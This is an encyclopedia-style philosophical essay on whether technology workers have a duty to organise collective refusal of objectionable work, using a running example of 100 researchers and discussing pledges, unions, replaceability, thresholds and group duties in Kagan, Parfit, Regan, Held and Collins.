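# Do technology workers have a duty to organise? Coordinated refusal, pledges and unions

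## What could be asked of technology workers beyond refusing alone?

A duty to organise would be a moral duty to join with others, or help bring them together, to do what none of them could do alone. For technology workers (engineers, data scientists, testers, operations staff, contractors), the question comes up when an employer assigns them work they believe is wrong, such as a weapons system, a surveillance tool or an artificial intelligence they consider dangerous. Philosophers have written about the lone refuser for well over a century, but their work on what people owe when only a group could change the outcome is much more recent.

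### Keeping out of a wrong and preventing it

One person's refusal of this kind is conscientious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* defines as refusing to conform to a rule, mandate or legal directive out of personal opposition to it. The familiar example is a conscript who refuses to serve. On the common view, the objector wants an exemption that preserves her own moral integrity, whereas people who practise civil disobedience address the public and want a law or policy to change. An engineer who asks for and gets a transfer off a targeting system has everything such an objector wants, even though someone else now works on the system.

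In *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience* (1849), the essay that gave civil disobedience its name, Henry David Thoreau called both for keeping out of a wrong and for working to stop it. Explaining why he would not pay tax to a government that upheld slavery and made war on Mexico, he wrote that nobody has a general duty to devote himself to eradicating even an enormous wrong, but "it is his duty, at least, to wash his hands of it". Elsewhere in the essay he asked for more, telling the reader to make his life "a counter friction to stop the machine". He could easily hold both views because he thought that withdrawal would work. If even one honest man in Massachusetts withdrew his support and went to jail for it, he wrote, that would be the abolition of slavery in America. Thoreau himself had gone to jail in 1846, but slavery lasted another nineteen years and ended after a civil war.

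The philosopher Bernard Williams gives a less hopeful case in *Against Utilitarianism*. George, a young chemist with a family and no job, hears of a post in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare, which he opposes. If he declines, the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder. Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, George should take the job. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does. Both sides agree that George's refusal would keep him out of the research but would not stop it.

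George also has no colleagues. Williams considers whether George's refusal might set an example, but dismisses the idea because his situation is not public enough and other chemists have probably made up their minds. A researcher who refuses in front of a large team, some of whom are wavering, might set one. The Stanford entry similarly says of conscientious objection in general that the effect can come close to that of a public protest when many people object at once.

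People disagree sharply about whether a refusal that changes nothing is still worth making. Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, describes one camp that believes nobody can stand silently by, whatever the consequences, and another that suspects the protester of wanting to be, or to look, morally pure. The case for organising does not depend on settling this, because people who admire solitary refusal and people who think it vain can both prefer a refusal that stops the project.

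Practitioners tend to make this point in terms of how hard workers are to replace. In *Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, written with unnamed contributors from large technology companies, Mohamed Abdalla (2025) judges that quitting without giving a reason does not affect the employer's conduct, though it spares the worker the moral injury of taking part. Losing one employee who does explain herself is also unlikely to change anything, while losing many probably would, since a company can easily replace two protesting workers but would struggle to replace 2,000. These judgements come from people with experience of such protests, and the guide offers no systematic evidence for them, though the reasoning about replacement is plausible.

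Keeping out of wrongdoing can also conflict with preventing it. A worker who resigns loses touch with colleagues she might have persuaded, but if she stays to persuade them, she goes on contributing her labour. Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer whom Abdalla quotes, came to think he was complicit in what he regarded as his employer's wrongs, even though he did no military work himself. He warned that organising does not absolve anyone of complicity indefinitely.

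### A team of one hundred

Suppose a company tells a team of 100 researchers to build a system that they all think is seriously wrong. The company can replace up to 29 of them. If 30 or more refuse, the project stops.

Twelve refusals therefore lead only to twelve new hires, and 29 refusals lead only to 29. Any 30 of the 100 researchers can stop the project by refusing, so no particular researcher's refusal is necessary, and the other 70 could keep working without saving the project. One person's refusal decides the outcome only if exactly 29 others refuse, and the next section works out how much weight to give that small chance.

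In practice, the threshold would be blurred, and neither the company nor the researchers would know it in advance. Real teams also disagree about whether a project is wrong at all. The example assumes agreement to separate the problem of acting together from the problem of being right, and later sections drop that assumption. Even if all 100 researchers agree, they may not know it. Each may privately think the system wrong and suppose that most of the others are content to build it.

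### Forms of joint action

Coordinated refusal means that several people decline the same work on a shared understanding that the others will too, so they need some way to reach that understanding. The forms below run from weakest to strongest in their capacity for acting together. Some of the weaker forms put an individual at more personal risk than some of the stronger ones.

An open letter commits a signatory only to having her name under a statement or demand, so she can sign it and still build the system without breaking her word. Abdalla classes letters and petitions as passive protest because company rules generally allow them and they don't disrupt work. He thinks they are useful for finding like-minded colleagues but close to worthless if nothing follows. In the team of 100, a letter might do much more, because each researcher would see from the 100 names that she was not alone.

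An unconditional pledge commits each signer to refuse certain work from the moment of signing, however few others sign. If twelve researchers sign, all twelve must refuse, the company replaces them, and the project continues without the people who cared most about stopping it. Unlike twelve separate objections, the pledge is a public promise that the signers can hold one another to.

A conditional pledge binds its signers only once a stated number of people have signed. If the number is 30, all thirty must refuse when the thirtieth person signs. Until then, signers can keep working or refuse on their own. This suits what economists and philosophers call an assurance problem, in which people would act if they were confident that enough others would, but lack that confidence. Somebody has to count the names and, if signers fear retaliation, keep them secret. The threshold can also be too low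 or too high. If it were 20, the 20 people who refused would be replaced, and if it were 60, the pledge might never take effect even though 50 people were willing. Even with a threshold of 30, if exactly 30 people sign and one backs out, only 29 will refuse.

A staff association is a standing body with members, officers and some procedure for deciding what to tell management. A member accepts its rules, may pay a subscription, and lets it speak for the membership even when she disagrees. Joining does not oblige her to refuse any work. Unlike a pledge about one project, an association can outlast a particular dispute, so members do not have to find each other first when the company next proposes something objectionable.

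A union goes further because it negotiates with the employer on its members' behalf over pay and conditions, and sometimes over other matters. It can usually call a lawful strike as well. Members pay dues and agree to follow the union's rules. Solidarity also requires them, at least ordinarily, to go along with majority decisions they opposed. This last commitment gives a union its force in a case like the example. If 51 of the 100 researchers voted to refuse and the other 49 honoured the vote, all 100 would refuse, which is more than three times the number needed to stop the project.

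In a strike, workers stop work together until the employer meets a demand. Each gives up pay, risks discipline or dismissal, and commits to staying out until the strike ends. Wildcat strikes, which workers call without a union, may be illegal, depending on the country. Abdalla distinguishes striking from refusing to build, where a worker openly declines one project or feature on principle but continues their other work. In a research strike, researchers do this together, declining specified research while staying in their jobs. The example requires only a research strike by 30 people. Abdalla's guide describes both strikes and refusals to build as historically among workers' most effective tools, in nearly identical words, so it doesn't help workers choose between them.

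### Duties, permissions and ideals

Saying that a researcher "should" join one of these efforts could mean that nobody could fairly criticise her for joining, that joining would be a good thing to do, or that she has a duty to join and does wrong if she stays out.

Moral philosophers long sorted acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden. In 1958 J. O. Urmson pointed out that this leaves no room for the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, which is good to do but not wrong to omit. Such acts are called supererogatory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) notes that many definitions require great sacrifice or risk. This matters to the argument over organising because some workers risk much more than others. A researcher whose right to live in the country depends on her job risks more by calling a meeting than a colleague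 with savings and citizenship does, so calling one may be heroic for her even if it is the colleague's duty.

Chan, a computer science graduate student whom Abdalla discusses, draws the same distinction between moral obligations, which people are to blame for failing to meet, and moral aspirations, which earn credit if met but no blame if not. He counts it as an obligation not to build AI systems that enable genocide, and as only an aspiration to choose the research with the greatest positive effect. This is much like Thoreau's remark about washing one's hands, which treats keeping out of a wrong as a duty but doing good as optional. To claim that workers have a duty to organise is to claim that at least some efforts to prevent a wrong are obligations. Showing that the outcome will be bad if nobody organises does not establish this, because failing to do more than duty requires can also have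 terrible results.

Philosophers call a duty pro tanto if it is real but can be outweighed. *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations* (Collins and Lawford-Smith, 2015) lists several obligations, including those to keep promises, avoid causing harm, help people in need and be reasonably partial to one's nearest and dearest. A researcher with a contract, a sick child and a dangerous project may have all four at once. When her child's needs outweigh her duty to help stop the project, she still has that duty, and it may well outweigh a lesser excuse, such as the wish to avoid an awkward conversation with her manager. Even a duty that prevails can leave her some choice about how to fulfil it. For example, she might fulfil a duty to help her colleagues act together by keeping the list of signatures, without ever speaking at a meeting.

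Another constraint is the principle that "ought implies can". *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) defends a version in which an agent has a pro tanto obligation at a given time to do only what she then has both the ability and the opportunity to do. A strong swimmer in a desert, for example, has the ability to swim but not the opportunity. Vranas argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action to potential actions, and potential actions to ability plus opportunity. Bradley (2024) discusses another argument, which starts from the idea that inability excuses. An opponent can reply that a person needs an excuse only if she failed to meet an obligation, and some philosophers reject the principle altogether. But even if the principle is false, "stop the project" is useless advice to a researcher who cannot stop it.

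In the example, a researcher's opportunity to stop the project depends on what other people do. If 29 colleagues have already refused and will not go back, she can stop the project by refusing too, so she has no excuse under the principle. If only twelve have refused, she cannot stop it by refusing, but in both cases she can ask a colleague what he thinks of the system.

When few of the hundred researchers have refused, the team cannot simply decide to stop the project, because it is an unorganised group, whose members share no procedure for making decisions. The company that employs them has such a procedure, so it can decide to replace 29 people and then do it. An association or a union would give the researchers one too. Philosophers disagree about whether a group without one can have duties at all. Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), holds that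 it cannot. She proposes that the individuals may instead have "collectivisation duties", which are duties to take steps towards forming an organised group that would then have the duty to act.

Drafting a conditional pledge and calling a meeting are both such steps. Any of the 100 workers could do either this week, although none of them can stop the project alone. Does any of them have a duty to organise a group that could stop it?

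## Does it matter if one engineer refuses and is replaced?

A researcher in the team of 100 might answer that she has no duty to organise, or even to refuse, because the company would simply hire someone else. Governments use the same defence. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, said of arms sales in 2002 that the result of stopping would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply", a remark that Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes as an example of a very common move. Spelled out for an engineer, the argument runs like this:

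1. If I refuse, someone else will do my part of the work.
2. My replacement will do it as well and as quickly as I would have.
3. So the project will have the same results whether or not I refuse.
4. If an act makes no difference to an outcome, that outcome gives nobody a reason for or against the act.
5. I have no other strong reason to refuse.
6. So I do nothing wrong if I keep working.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the fourth step, which *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr 2021) discusses as part of "the inefficacy argument". But the claims about replacement need checking too. All 100 researchers can reason this way, and if they do, they will build a system that each of them thinks is seriously wrong.

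### Who the replacement is

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measures a worker's impact by comparing her with whoever would otherwise have had the job. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. He applies the same comparison to harm. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who takes a well-paid engineering job at a petrochemical company so that she can give much of her salary away. More people want such jobs than can get them, so someone else would do the work if she didn't. Since Sophie cares about the climate, she might even emit less carbon dioxide than her replacement would have.

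This comparison often counts against the second step, because two engineers are rarely interchangeable. A slower replacement would delay the project, and a less scrupulous one would make it worse, as George's rival would have done in Williams's story. MacAskill's strongest example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. An engineer who stays and does her job as well as anyone else would can't defend her choice on the same grounds. MacAskill doesn't claim that being replaceable justifies taking any job. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard, and he ranks careers by how much altruistic reason there is to choose them, without saying which are obligatory.

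Comparing one worker with one replacement may also be incomplete. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this comparison the Simple Analysis and objects that one replacement leads to another. The researcher who takes over the objectionable project leaves another job, which someone else then fills. If he came from a hospital, the hospital may bear some of the harm caused by the refusal, and if he came from another objectionable project, that project may slow down.

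In the running example, whether someone else would do a researcher's part if she refused depends on how many of her colleagues also refuse. How easily real AI companies could replace their researchers is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

### The chance of being decisive

One more refusal is decisive only if exactly 29 of the other 99 researchers refuse. If each of them refuses independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of this is the number of ways of choosing 29 people from 99, multiplied by *p*²⁹ and by (1 − *p*)⁷⁰. Suppose also that the system would injure 1,000 people, and that stopping the project would prevent all of these injuries. Multiplying the chance by 1,000 then gives the number of injuries that one more refusal can be expected to prevent.

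| Chance that each colleague refuses | Chance that exactly 29 of 99 refuse | Expected injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1 in 220 trillion | practically none |
| 20% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 30% | 8.7% | 87 |
| 40% | 0.8% | 8 |

At 20% or 30%, refusing does a lot of expected good, and many people would think it worth losing a job for. At 40%, her refusal is less likely to make the difference, because the project will probably stop even if she doesn't refuse. At 5%, one refusal would save less than a ten-thousandth of a life in expectation, even if eight billion lives were at stake.

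But no researcher knows her colleagues well enough to rely on a figure like one in 220 trillion. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the true rate is 30% rather than 5%, her chance of being decisive rises to about 0.09%, almost entirely because she may have misjudged her colleagues. That amounts to nearly one injury prevented on average.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. People who work together talk, read the same open letters and notice who has resigned, so their refusals tend to cluster. Suppose the team holds a meeting that is equally likely to go well or badly, and each colleague is 55% likely to refuse if it goes well and 5% likely if it goes badly. The average chance of refusing is still 30%, but the chance of exactly 29 refusals drops from 8.7% to less than one in ten million, even though the project now stops about half the time. Clustering can also raise the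 chance. If nine teams in ten are timid, with each member 2% likely to refuse, and one in ten is bold, with each member 30% likely, the average chance of refusing is about 5%. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of team she is in has about a 0.9% chance of being decisive.

Colleagues who talk can also change each other's minds. If each colleague is 20% likely to refuse and our researcher wins over two who would otherwise have stayed, her choice decides the outcome if 27, 28 or 29 others would have refused without her. The chance is about 4%, five times what it would be if she refused without persuading anyone. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to talk to her colleagues before she refuses.

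Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses the same kind of calculation to defend consequentialism, the view that judges acts by their results. In his main example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of making another 25 chickens suffer, so on average buying one chicken makes one more chicken suffer. Kagan points out that a shopper's place in the queue doesn't matter. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, each of them could have prevented the order by not buying, and if 26 do, none of them could. Likewise, if exactly 29 researchers refuse, each of the 71 who stay could have stopped the project.

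The researcher's case for refusing is weaker than the shopper's case for not buying. The butcher reorders after every 25 sales, so a threshold is always close, whereas the project has only one threshold, at 30 refusals. The researcher would have a 1% chance of being decisive if every number of other refusals from 0 to 99 were equally likely, but she usually knows more than that. Kagan accepts that knowing more can entirely remove the reason to abstain. If the shopper learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens, consequentialists have no objection to her buying one, unless she encourages others by doing so. Likewise, on this view, a researcher has no reason to refuse if she knows that only twelve others will and that she cannot influence the rest. Butterflies and Wheels is therefore too quick to claim that even consequentialist theories cannot justify the "someone else will" argument.

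Other philosophers doubt that expected consequences solve the problem even in ordinary cases. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Kagan, Parfit and others who have relied on them. In the example, dividing the good of stopping the project by 100 gives an average of ten injuries prevented per researcher. One difficulty is that a researcher who knows the company can absorb 29 departures is not justified in treating this average as her own expected effect.

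### What people do together

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) prompted Kagan's paper, counts ignoring small chances as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". Another is to assume that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only that act's own effects matter. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit argues that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If he is right, the fourth step of the replaceability argument fails. Each of the 100 researchers may act wrongly in building the system, even though none could have stopped it alone.

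It doesn't follow that each researcher is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Dividing up results like this gives bad advice, as *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan 1980) shows with a case much like the running example. A benefit worth 50 units requires at least 60 of 100 people to take part, and anyone who doesn't take part can do one unit of good elsewhere. Fifty-nine are taking part. If the sixtieth person counts only her share, 50/60 of a unit, she will go elsewhere, and all 50 units will be lost. Parfit describes the opposite error, in which counting shares leads someone to join when she isn't needed. If four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, a fifth who could save ten other lives should save them instead. A researcher who knows that 40 colleagues have already refused and won't change their minds is in the fifth rescuer's position.

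Parfit's account is hard to apply to cases like this one. He says that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. When all 100 researchers stay, any 30 of them fit that description, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit notices the same problem when five people turn up to a rescue that needs four, and says that he must add a further claim. Kagan's worry is more basic, because a person is only a member of the group, and it is unclear whether she inherits the group's duties or what she should do when they conflict with her own. Even if all 100 researchers are acting wrongly together, that does not settle whether one of them should give up her job while the other 99 keep theirs.

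### Helping and taking part

One person's contribution can seem too small to make a difference. An engineer's departure might delay a large project by an hour that nobody notices. Kagan denies that a large harm can consist entirely of steps nobody notices. If flipping a thousand switches one by one takes a victim from no pain to agony, his answer to "are you in pain?" must change at some switch, so at least one switch makes a difference he can feel.

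Julia Nefsky's reply depends less on thresholds. In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), she argues that an act can play a significant part in bringing about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a woman who votes for Clinton because she thinks her vote makes real progress towards a Clinton victory. When pressed, the voter admits that her vote almost certainly won't change the result, and she may appeal to civic duty instead. Nefsky believes that the voter's original view was right. By the same reasoning, the thirteenth researcher to refuse can make progress towards the 30 refusals needed, even if she is not decisive. It is harder to see how the forty-first could, once the project has stopped.

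Against this, James Fanciullo argues in *What is the point of helping?* that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in some cases, so we may never have a reason to help in her sense. He adds that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it cannot be the one Nefsky identifies. An engineer also needs to know how strong her reason to refuse is. If she may lose her job, knowing that she would be helping is not enough, because it matters a great deal whether two colleagues or 28 are refusing with her.

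Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person is accountable for what she intentionally takes part in, whether or not her part changes the outcome. He thinks that most of the gravest harms of modern life come from people acting together through institutions, and that individuals rarely make a difference to whether these harms happen. If people were responsible only for the effects of their own acts, nobody would be responsible for much of this harm. One of his examples is helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerously defective fuel system. On his view, an engineer who helped design the car is accountable even if another engineer would have done the work in her place.

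For Kutz, people take part in what a group does when they act on an intention to contribute to it. A researcher who wants the system to work fits this description better than one who dislikes it, does what her manager asks and thinks mainly about her salary. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers an alternative that might include the second researcher too, in which people can be complicit because they hold a professional role that depends on the organisation's principles. But this account might also include engineers who never touch the objectionable project.

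Kutz gives an engineer a reason to refuse that does not depend on the odds of changing the outcome, which offers a reply to the fifth step of the argument. MacAskill is more doubtful about reasons that rest on personal integrity. He grants that George has such a reason, but says that many young people choosing a career have no deep commitment against the work on offer. Schindler's case suggests that avoiding complicity cannot always come first, since he saved people by taking part. Once a researcher has transferred to other work, wanting to avoid complicity also gives her no further reason to help 30 others refuse.

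### Two buttons

Regan shows that a group can go wrong even when every member does what they should, given what everyone else does. He imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. The numbers are the total value of each outcome, so the two have no conflicting interests.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

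Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the result would have been 0 instead of 6, so he did the best he could given Poof's choice. The same is true of Poof. Regan is criticising act-utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative open to the agent. Both men satisfied the theory, yet they produced 6 when they could have produced 10. They would also have satisfied it if both had pushed, so the theory allows the best result but doesn't guarantee it.

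Whiff and Poof could be the only two engineers who can run a harmful system, with pushing a button standing for refusing to work. Either could run the system alone. If both refuse, it stops. If only one refuses, she loses her job and the system keeps running. If neither refuses, it keeps running and both keep their jobs. The team of 100 can get stuck in the same way. When nobody else is refusing, an engineer who refuses loses her job without stopping the system, so all 100 may keep working, each doing the best she can given what the others do.

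Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, but argues that they can't get this from act-utilitarianism, because they also satisfy it if neither pushes. It isn't enough for each to treat the other as equally likely to push or not. In the original case, pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing 3, so both push. But suppose that Whiff pushing alone were worth 5 instead of 0. Whiff would still push, but Poof would expect 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he would not. They would end up with 5, less than if neither had pushed.

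Even an agreement may not help Whiff and Poof. If Poof is going to break it, Whiff does best to break it too, so both can break it and still satisfy act-utilitarianism. Peter Singer and J. L. Mackie argue that if an agreement makes each party even slightly more confident in the other, that confidence will grow until both have reason to keep the agreement. Regan answers that they have not shown why an agreement would have even this slight effect on people who care only about consequences. Real engineers are easier to organise, since many of them keep promises simply because they made them. A pledge can therefore give them an assurance that Whiff and Poof lack.

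Parfit says that in cases like this each person may have acted rightly although together they acted wrongly. He adds that, when deciding what to do, people should usually aim for the best outcome because others are likely to do the same. That advice is reasonable for two people who are choosing whether to press buttons and have nothing to lose, but a researcher who could lose her livelihood needs better grounds for thinking that 29 colleagues will join her.

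Regan concludes that the usual theories fail because of their form. He argues that no theory of the form "an agent should do the act which..." can guarantee that the people who follow it, however many there are, will together produce the best results they can, given what everyone else does. His alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, has each person first find out who else is willing and able to co-operate, and then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If 35 of the 100 researchers are willing, the best plan may well be to refuse together. If only 12 are, it may be to keep working for now and look for 18 more. A researcher skips the first step if she resigns without asking anyone, or if she keeps working because she assumes that nobody would join her.

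## Can workers who are not organised have a duty together?

Suppose none of the 100 researchers has yet talked to the others about refusing, and they have no association, pledge or list of names. Do they already have a duty to act together? In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people, who merely happen to be in the same place and have no way of making decisions as a group, can be to blame for what they fail to do together.

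### Strangers in a subway car

In Held's best-known case, one passenger in a subway car attacks another while several strangers look on. Together they could stop him, and any reasonable person would see that they should, but they do nothing. Held considers the strangers responsible, as a collection, for failing to act as a group. In another of her cases, where it isn't obvious what to do, some passers-by could free a man from a collapsed building if they worked together, but they can't agree on a method, and he dies. Held thinks they may be to blame for failing to organise themselves into a group that could have chosen a method, though not for failing to use any particular one. A hundred researchers who dislike a project but can't agree whether to petition, refuse or resign are more like these passers-by than like the strangers on the subway.

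Held thinks people can be blamed for an action only if they know what they are doing. Schmid (2016) repeats her examples in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. A man who throws explosives through the window of a house is responsible for killing the person inside, even if he didn't know anyone was home, but a man who rings a doorbell that someone has secretly wired to a bomb is not. A researcher with no means of learning that her model will guide weapons is like the man who rings the doorbell, but one who could have asked and chose not to is closer to the man who throws the explosives.

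Held also thinks that if a random collection is responsible for failing to do something, every member is responsible for it too, though perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid doubts this. In his version of the subway case, no passenger could subdue the attacker alone, but two could together. No passenger had a duty to get hurt trying alone. Each might be to blame for not looking for a partner, but that is a failure of individuals and not yet of the collection. Schmid then imagines a passenger who calls the police and asks aloud for help while everyone else avoids her eye. She has done nothing wrong, even though the collection of passengers, which includes her, has still failed the victim.

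Schmid himself thinks a failure belongs to "us" when we are jointly aware of what is happening and what we should do about it. Those who then refuse to help are personally responsible for the group's failure, but the passenger who asked them is not. A researcher has a similar defence if she proposes a joint refusal and her colleagues read the proposal but ignore it. If they never received it, she still needs to get their attention.

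Some of Held's critics doubted that her strangers were unorganised. In 1971 Stanley Bates objected that the people in her examples all have at least an informal way of making decisions and discuss what they might do, as Petersson (2007) notes in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*. Petersson adds that we can't identify which group to blame from causation alone. If two people could have lifted a girder off an injured man, any two people who didn't lift it were equally involved in his death, but it would be unjust to blame just any two people. The same problem arises in the running example, where about 29 septillion different sets of 30 researchers can be drawn from a team of 100, and any of these sets could have stopped the project.

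Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts that a group may fairly be punished for harm it caused unintentionally. He compares this to strict liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for an unsafe product even if it was not at fault. Petersson replies that strict liability leaves guilt aside and exists mainly to compensate victims and prevent accidents. He thinks people act as a group only when each sees herself as part of a unit that acts, and when this helps explain what she does. A group can meet this condition without a voting procedure, but sharing an employer is not enough.

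The researchers are still deciding what to do, so besides understanding blame after the event, they need to know what they owe now and whether they can owe anything as a group.

### The agency objection

The main argument that they cannot goes as follows:

1. Only agents can have duties.
2. An agent must be able to deliberate and decide what to do.
3. An unorganised group can do neither, because it has no procedure for turning its members' views into a decision.
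4. So an unorganised group has no duties.

Stephanie Collins, whose idea of collectivisation duties came up earlier, defends this conclusion in *Group Duties* (2019), a book on which groups can have duties and what follows for their members. Björnsson sets out her argument for tying duties to decisions step by step in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*. It starts from the difference between fulfilling a duty and merely behaving as it requires. On her view, whoever fulfils a duty deserves moral praise, which requires having acted for the reasons that made the act right. Collins thinks that acting for those reasons takes a decision. Since anything with duties must be able to fulfil at least one of them, it must be able to decide.

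Collins thinks this is also the best explanation of why adults have duties while babies and dogs do not. A well-trained dog can be reliably gentle with children, but it never decides to be gentle because it owes them gentleness. The members of an unorganised group can each make such decisions, but Collins argues that the group is not a further decision-maker. On this view, each of the 100 researchers has duties, but the group has none of its own.

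### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

Collins sorts all groups into three kinds. A *collective* has a procedure that turns beliefs and preferences into decisions and can respond to moral considerations. Its members have committed, at least tacitly, to following this procedure, which is distinct from how any one member decides. A *coalition* has no such procedure, but its members share a goal, know that they share it and are disposed to work together towards it. Any other group is a *combination*.

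| Group | Kind | Can the group itself have duties? |
|---|---|---|
| All AI engineers | Combination | No |
| AI engineers who want a slowdown and know that others do too | Coalition | No |
| A recognised union of AI engineers | Collective | Yes |

The engineers who want a slowdown are the hardest to classify. If each of them wants one privately and assumes that the others don't, they are only a combination, however many there are. An open letter could quickly make them a coalition by showing them who else wants a slowdown. It wouldn't make them a collective, because they would still have no way to decide together what to do next. Gendreau (2020), reviewing *Group Duties*, gives the parallel example of all the people in the world who want to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They share an aim but have no way to choose a plan or assign tasks.

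A group can count as a collective without an employer's recognition or a constitution. Friends who talk until they agree on a weekend outing are a collective, so twelve researchers who meet over lunch and agree to decide by consensus would be one too. A group run by one leader, such as someone who assigns the jobs, can also qualify if its members accept the arrangement and are free to leave. Gendreau asks how much members must know about a decision procedure before they count as committed to it. Someone might join believing that the leader weighs the group's interests, but leave at once if she learned that he decides by rolling dice. A milder form of this doubt applies to a union member who has never read the rulebook.

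The researchers already belong to one collective, their employer. The employer can have duties, including a duty not to build the system, but the researchers cannot use its decision-making procedure to decide together whether to refuse its work.

People outside collectives still have duties. According to Collins, when no other group is better placed to bring about a morally important outcome, each member of an unorganised group must respond to the others with the aim of bringing it about or forming a collective that could. She takes the claim that strangers on a beach "ought to rescue the swimmer" as shorthand for what each of them ought to do.

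### One duty held by many people

Collins's opponents can accept that unorganised groups are not agents, because they deny that a duty needs a single bearer. On their view, 100 people can have one duty between them. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, agrees that unorganised groups have no established decision-making procedure and no identity apart from their members. But she notes that several philosophers, including her, have argued that people in some of these groups may be able to act jointly. If two hikers can lift a tree only together, neither can have an individual duty to lift it, but perhaps they can have a joint duty to do so.

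Bill Wringe goes further and argues that joint duties explain individual ones. Each person ought to do her part because the group ought to bring about the result. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, applies this to climate change. If one person's emissions make no discernible difference, a duty to reduce them looks groundless on its own, but reducing them may still be her part of something that people ought to do together. Similarly, a researcher whose refusal would only get her replaced can still have a duty to refuse, provided that she and her colleagues have a duty to stop the project and refusing is her part of it.

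Collins thinks the team's ability to prevent a thousand injuries, and the great importance of preventing them, are enough to explain why each researcher should do her part, with no need for a joint duty. If she is right, a researcher can answer the argument from replaceability without believing in joint duties.

Someone deciding what to do with others can ask "What should I do, given what they will do?" or "What should we do, and what is my part in it?" Philosophers and economists call the second approach "we-reasoning" or "team reasoning". In Regan's two-button case, if both men ask what they should do together, they will conclude that they should push, and each will push. According to Schulz, Schwenkenbecher holds that people ought to reason this way when they recognise that something they could do together is morally best. Defenders of joint duties can add that each researcher can reason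 from the thought "we ought to stop this project", even if there is no group mind to think it.

Collins answers that this doesn't show whose duty it is. She could work out what her dog ought to do from the dog's point of view, but that wouldn't give the dog a duty. She proposes "coalition-reasoning" instead of we-reasoning. When people know that they share a goal, and all believe that the same combination of actions would best achieve it, each may presume that the others will do their parts, and then do her own part.

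Collins's presumption is hard to justify. If each of us will push only if we expect the other to, we can both know that pushing is best without knowing what the other expects. Collins replies that the common belief about the best plan is a premise of the reasoning, and no more mysterious than her opponents' shift from "I" to "we". That seems fair, but it gives neither side an advantage, since both need something beyond ordinary calculation about what others will do. Under either way of reasoning, the researchers still need to find out what their colleagues think. Collins herself says that where most people are still pursuing an ordinary goal, such as a comfortable life, each person should assume that the others will continue to do so.

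A group's abilities also limit what its members can owe jointly. Felix Pinkert has argued that people may be able to do something together straight away or only after getting organised. Björnsson quotes a test that Collins uses for groups that are not agents. Each member must be able to contribute to the outcome, and once enough members contribute, each must do her part in a pattern that will reliably secure it. The 100 researchers could pass, because they work together and would soon notice one another's refusals. "All AI engineers" would have trouble passing if the outcome were a worldwide halt, since engineers at one company might react to a walkout at another by working faster.

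### A human chain without a committee

Gunnar Björnsson's commentary on *Group Duties*, one of several published in the *Journal of Social Ontology* in 2020, concentrates on the word "decision". In one of his examples, a destitute woman called Fara never considers keeping a wallet that a stranger has left on the seat beside her. She seems to have done her duty, and for the right reasons, but she didn't decide not to steal. If an unconscious process counts as a decision, she did decide, but Björnsson sees no reason to think that a group needs a procedure to make decisions of such a thin kind. He describes strangers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. One starts towards the swimmer, others follow, and each coordinates with those next to her until they have formed a human chain. They save the swimmer without agreeing on a way to make decisions.

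Björnsson also doubts that the line between organised and unorganised groups is in the right place. Strangers can become organised as soon as one suggests a plan and the others agree, whereas some parliaments take years to decide anything. He asks why the parliament should have duties and the strangers none. Collins answers that being able to acquire a procedure is not the same as having one. A decision shapes the later intentions and actions of whoever made it, and an unorganised group has no intentions of its own to shape. On Fara, Collins replies that she deserves praise if she made earlier decisions about what sort of person to be, and that if she never did, people may admire her without praising her. Björnsson's objection about timing is harder to answer, because a team that could hold a vote this afternoon is in practice better able to decide than an association that must wait for its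 annual conference.

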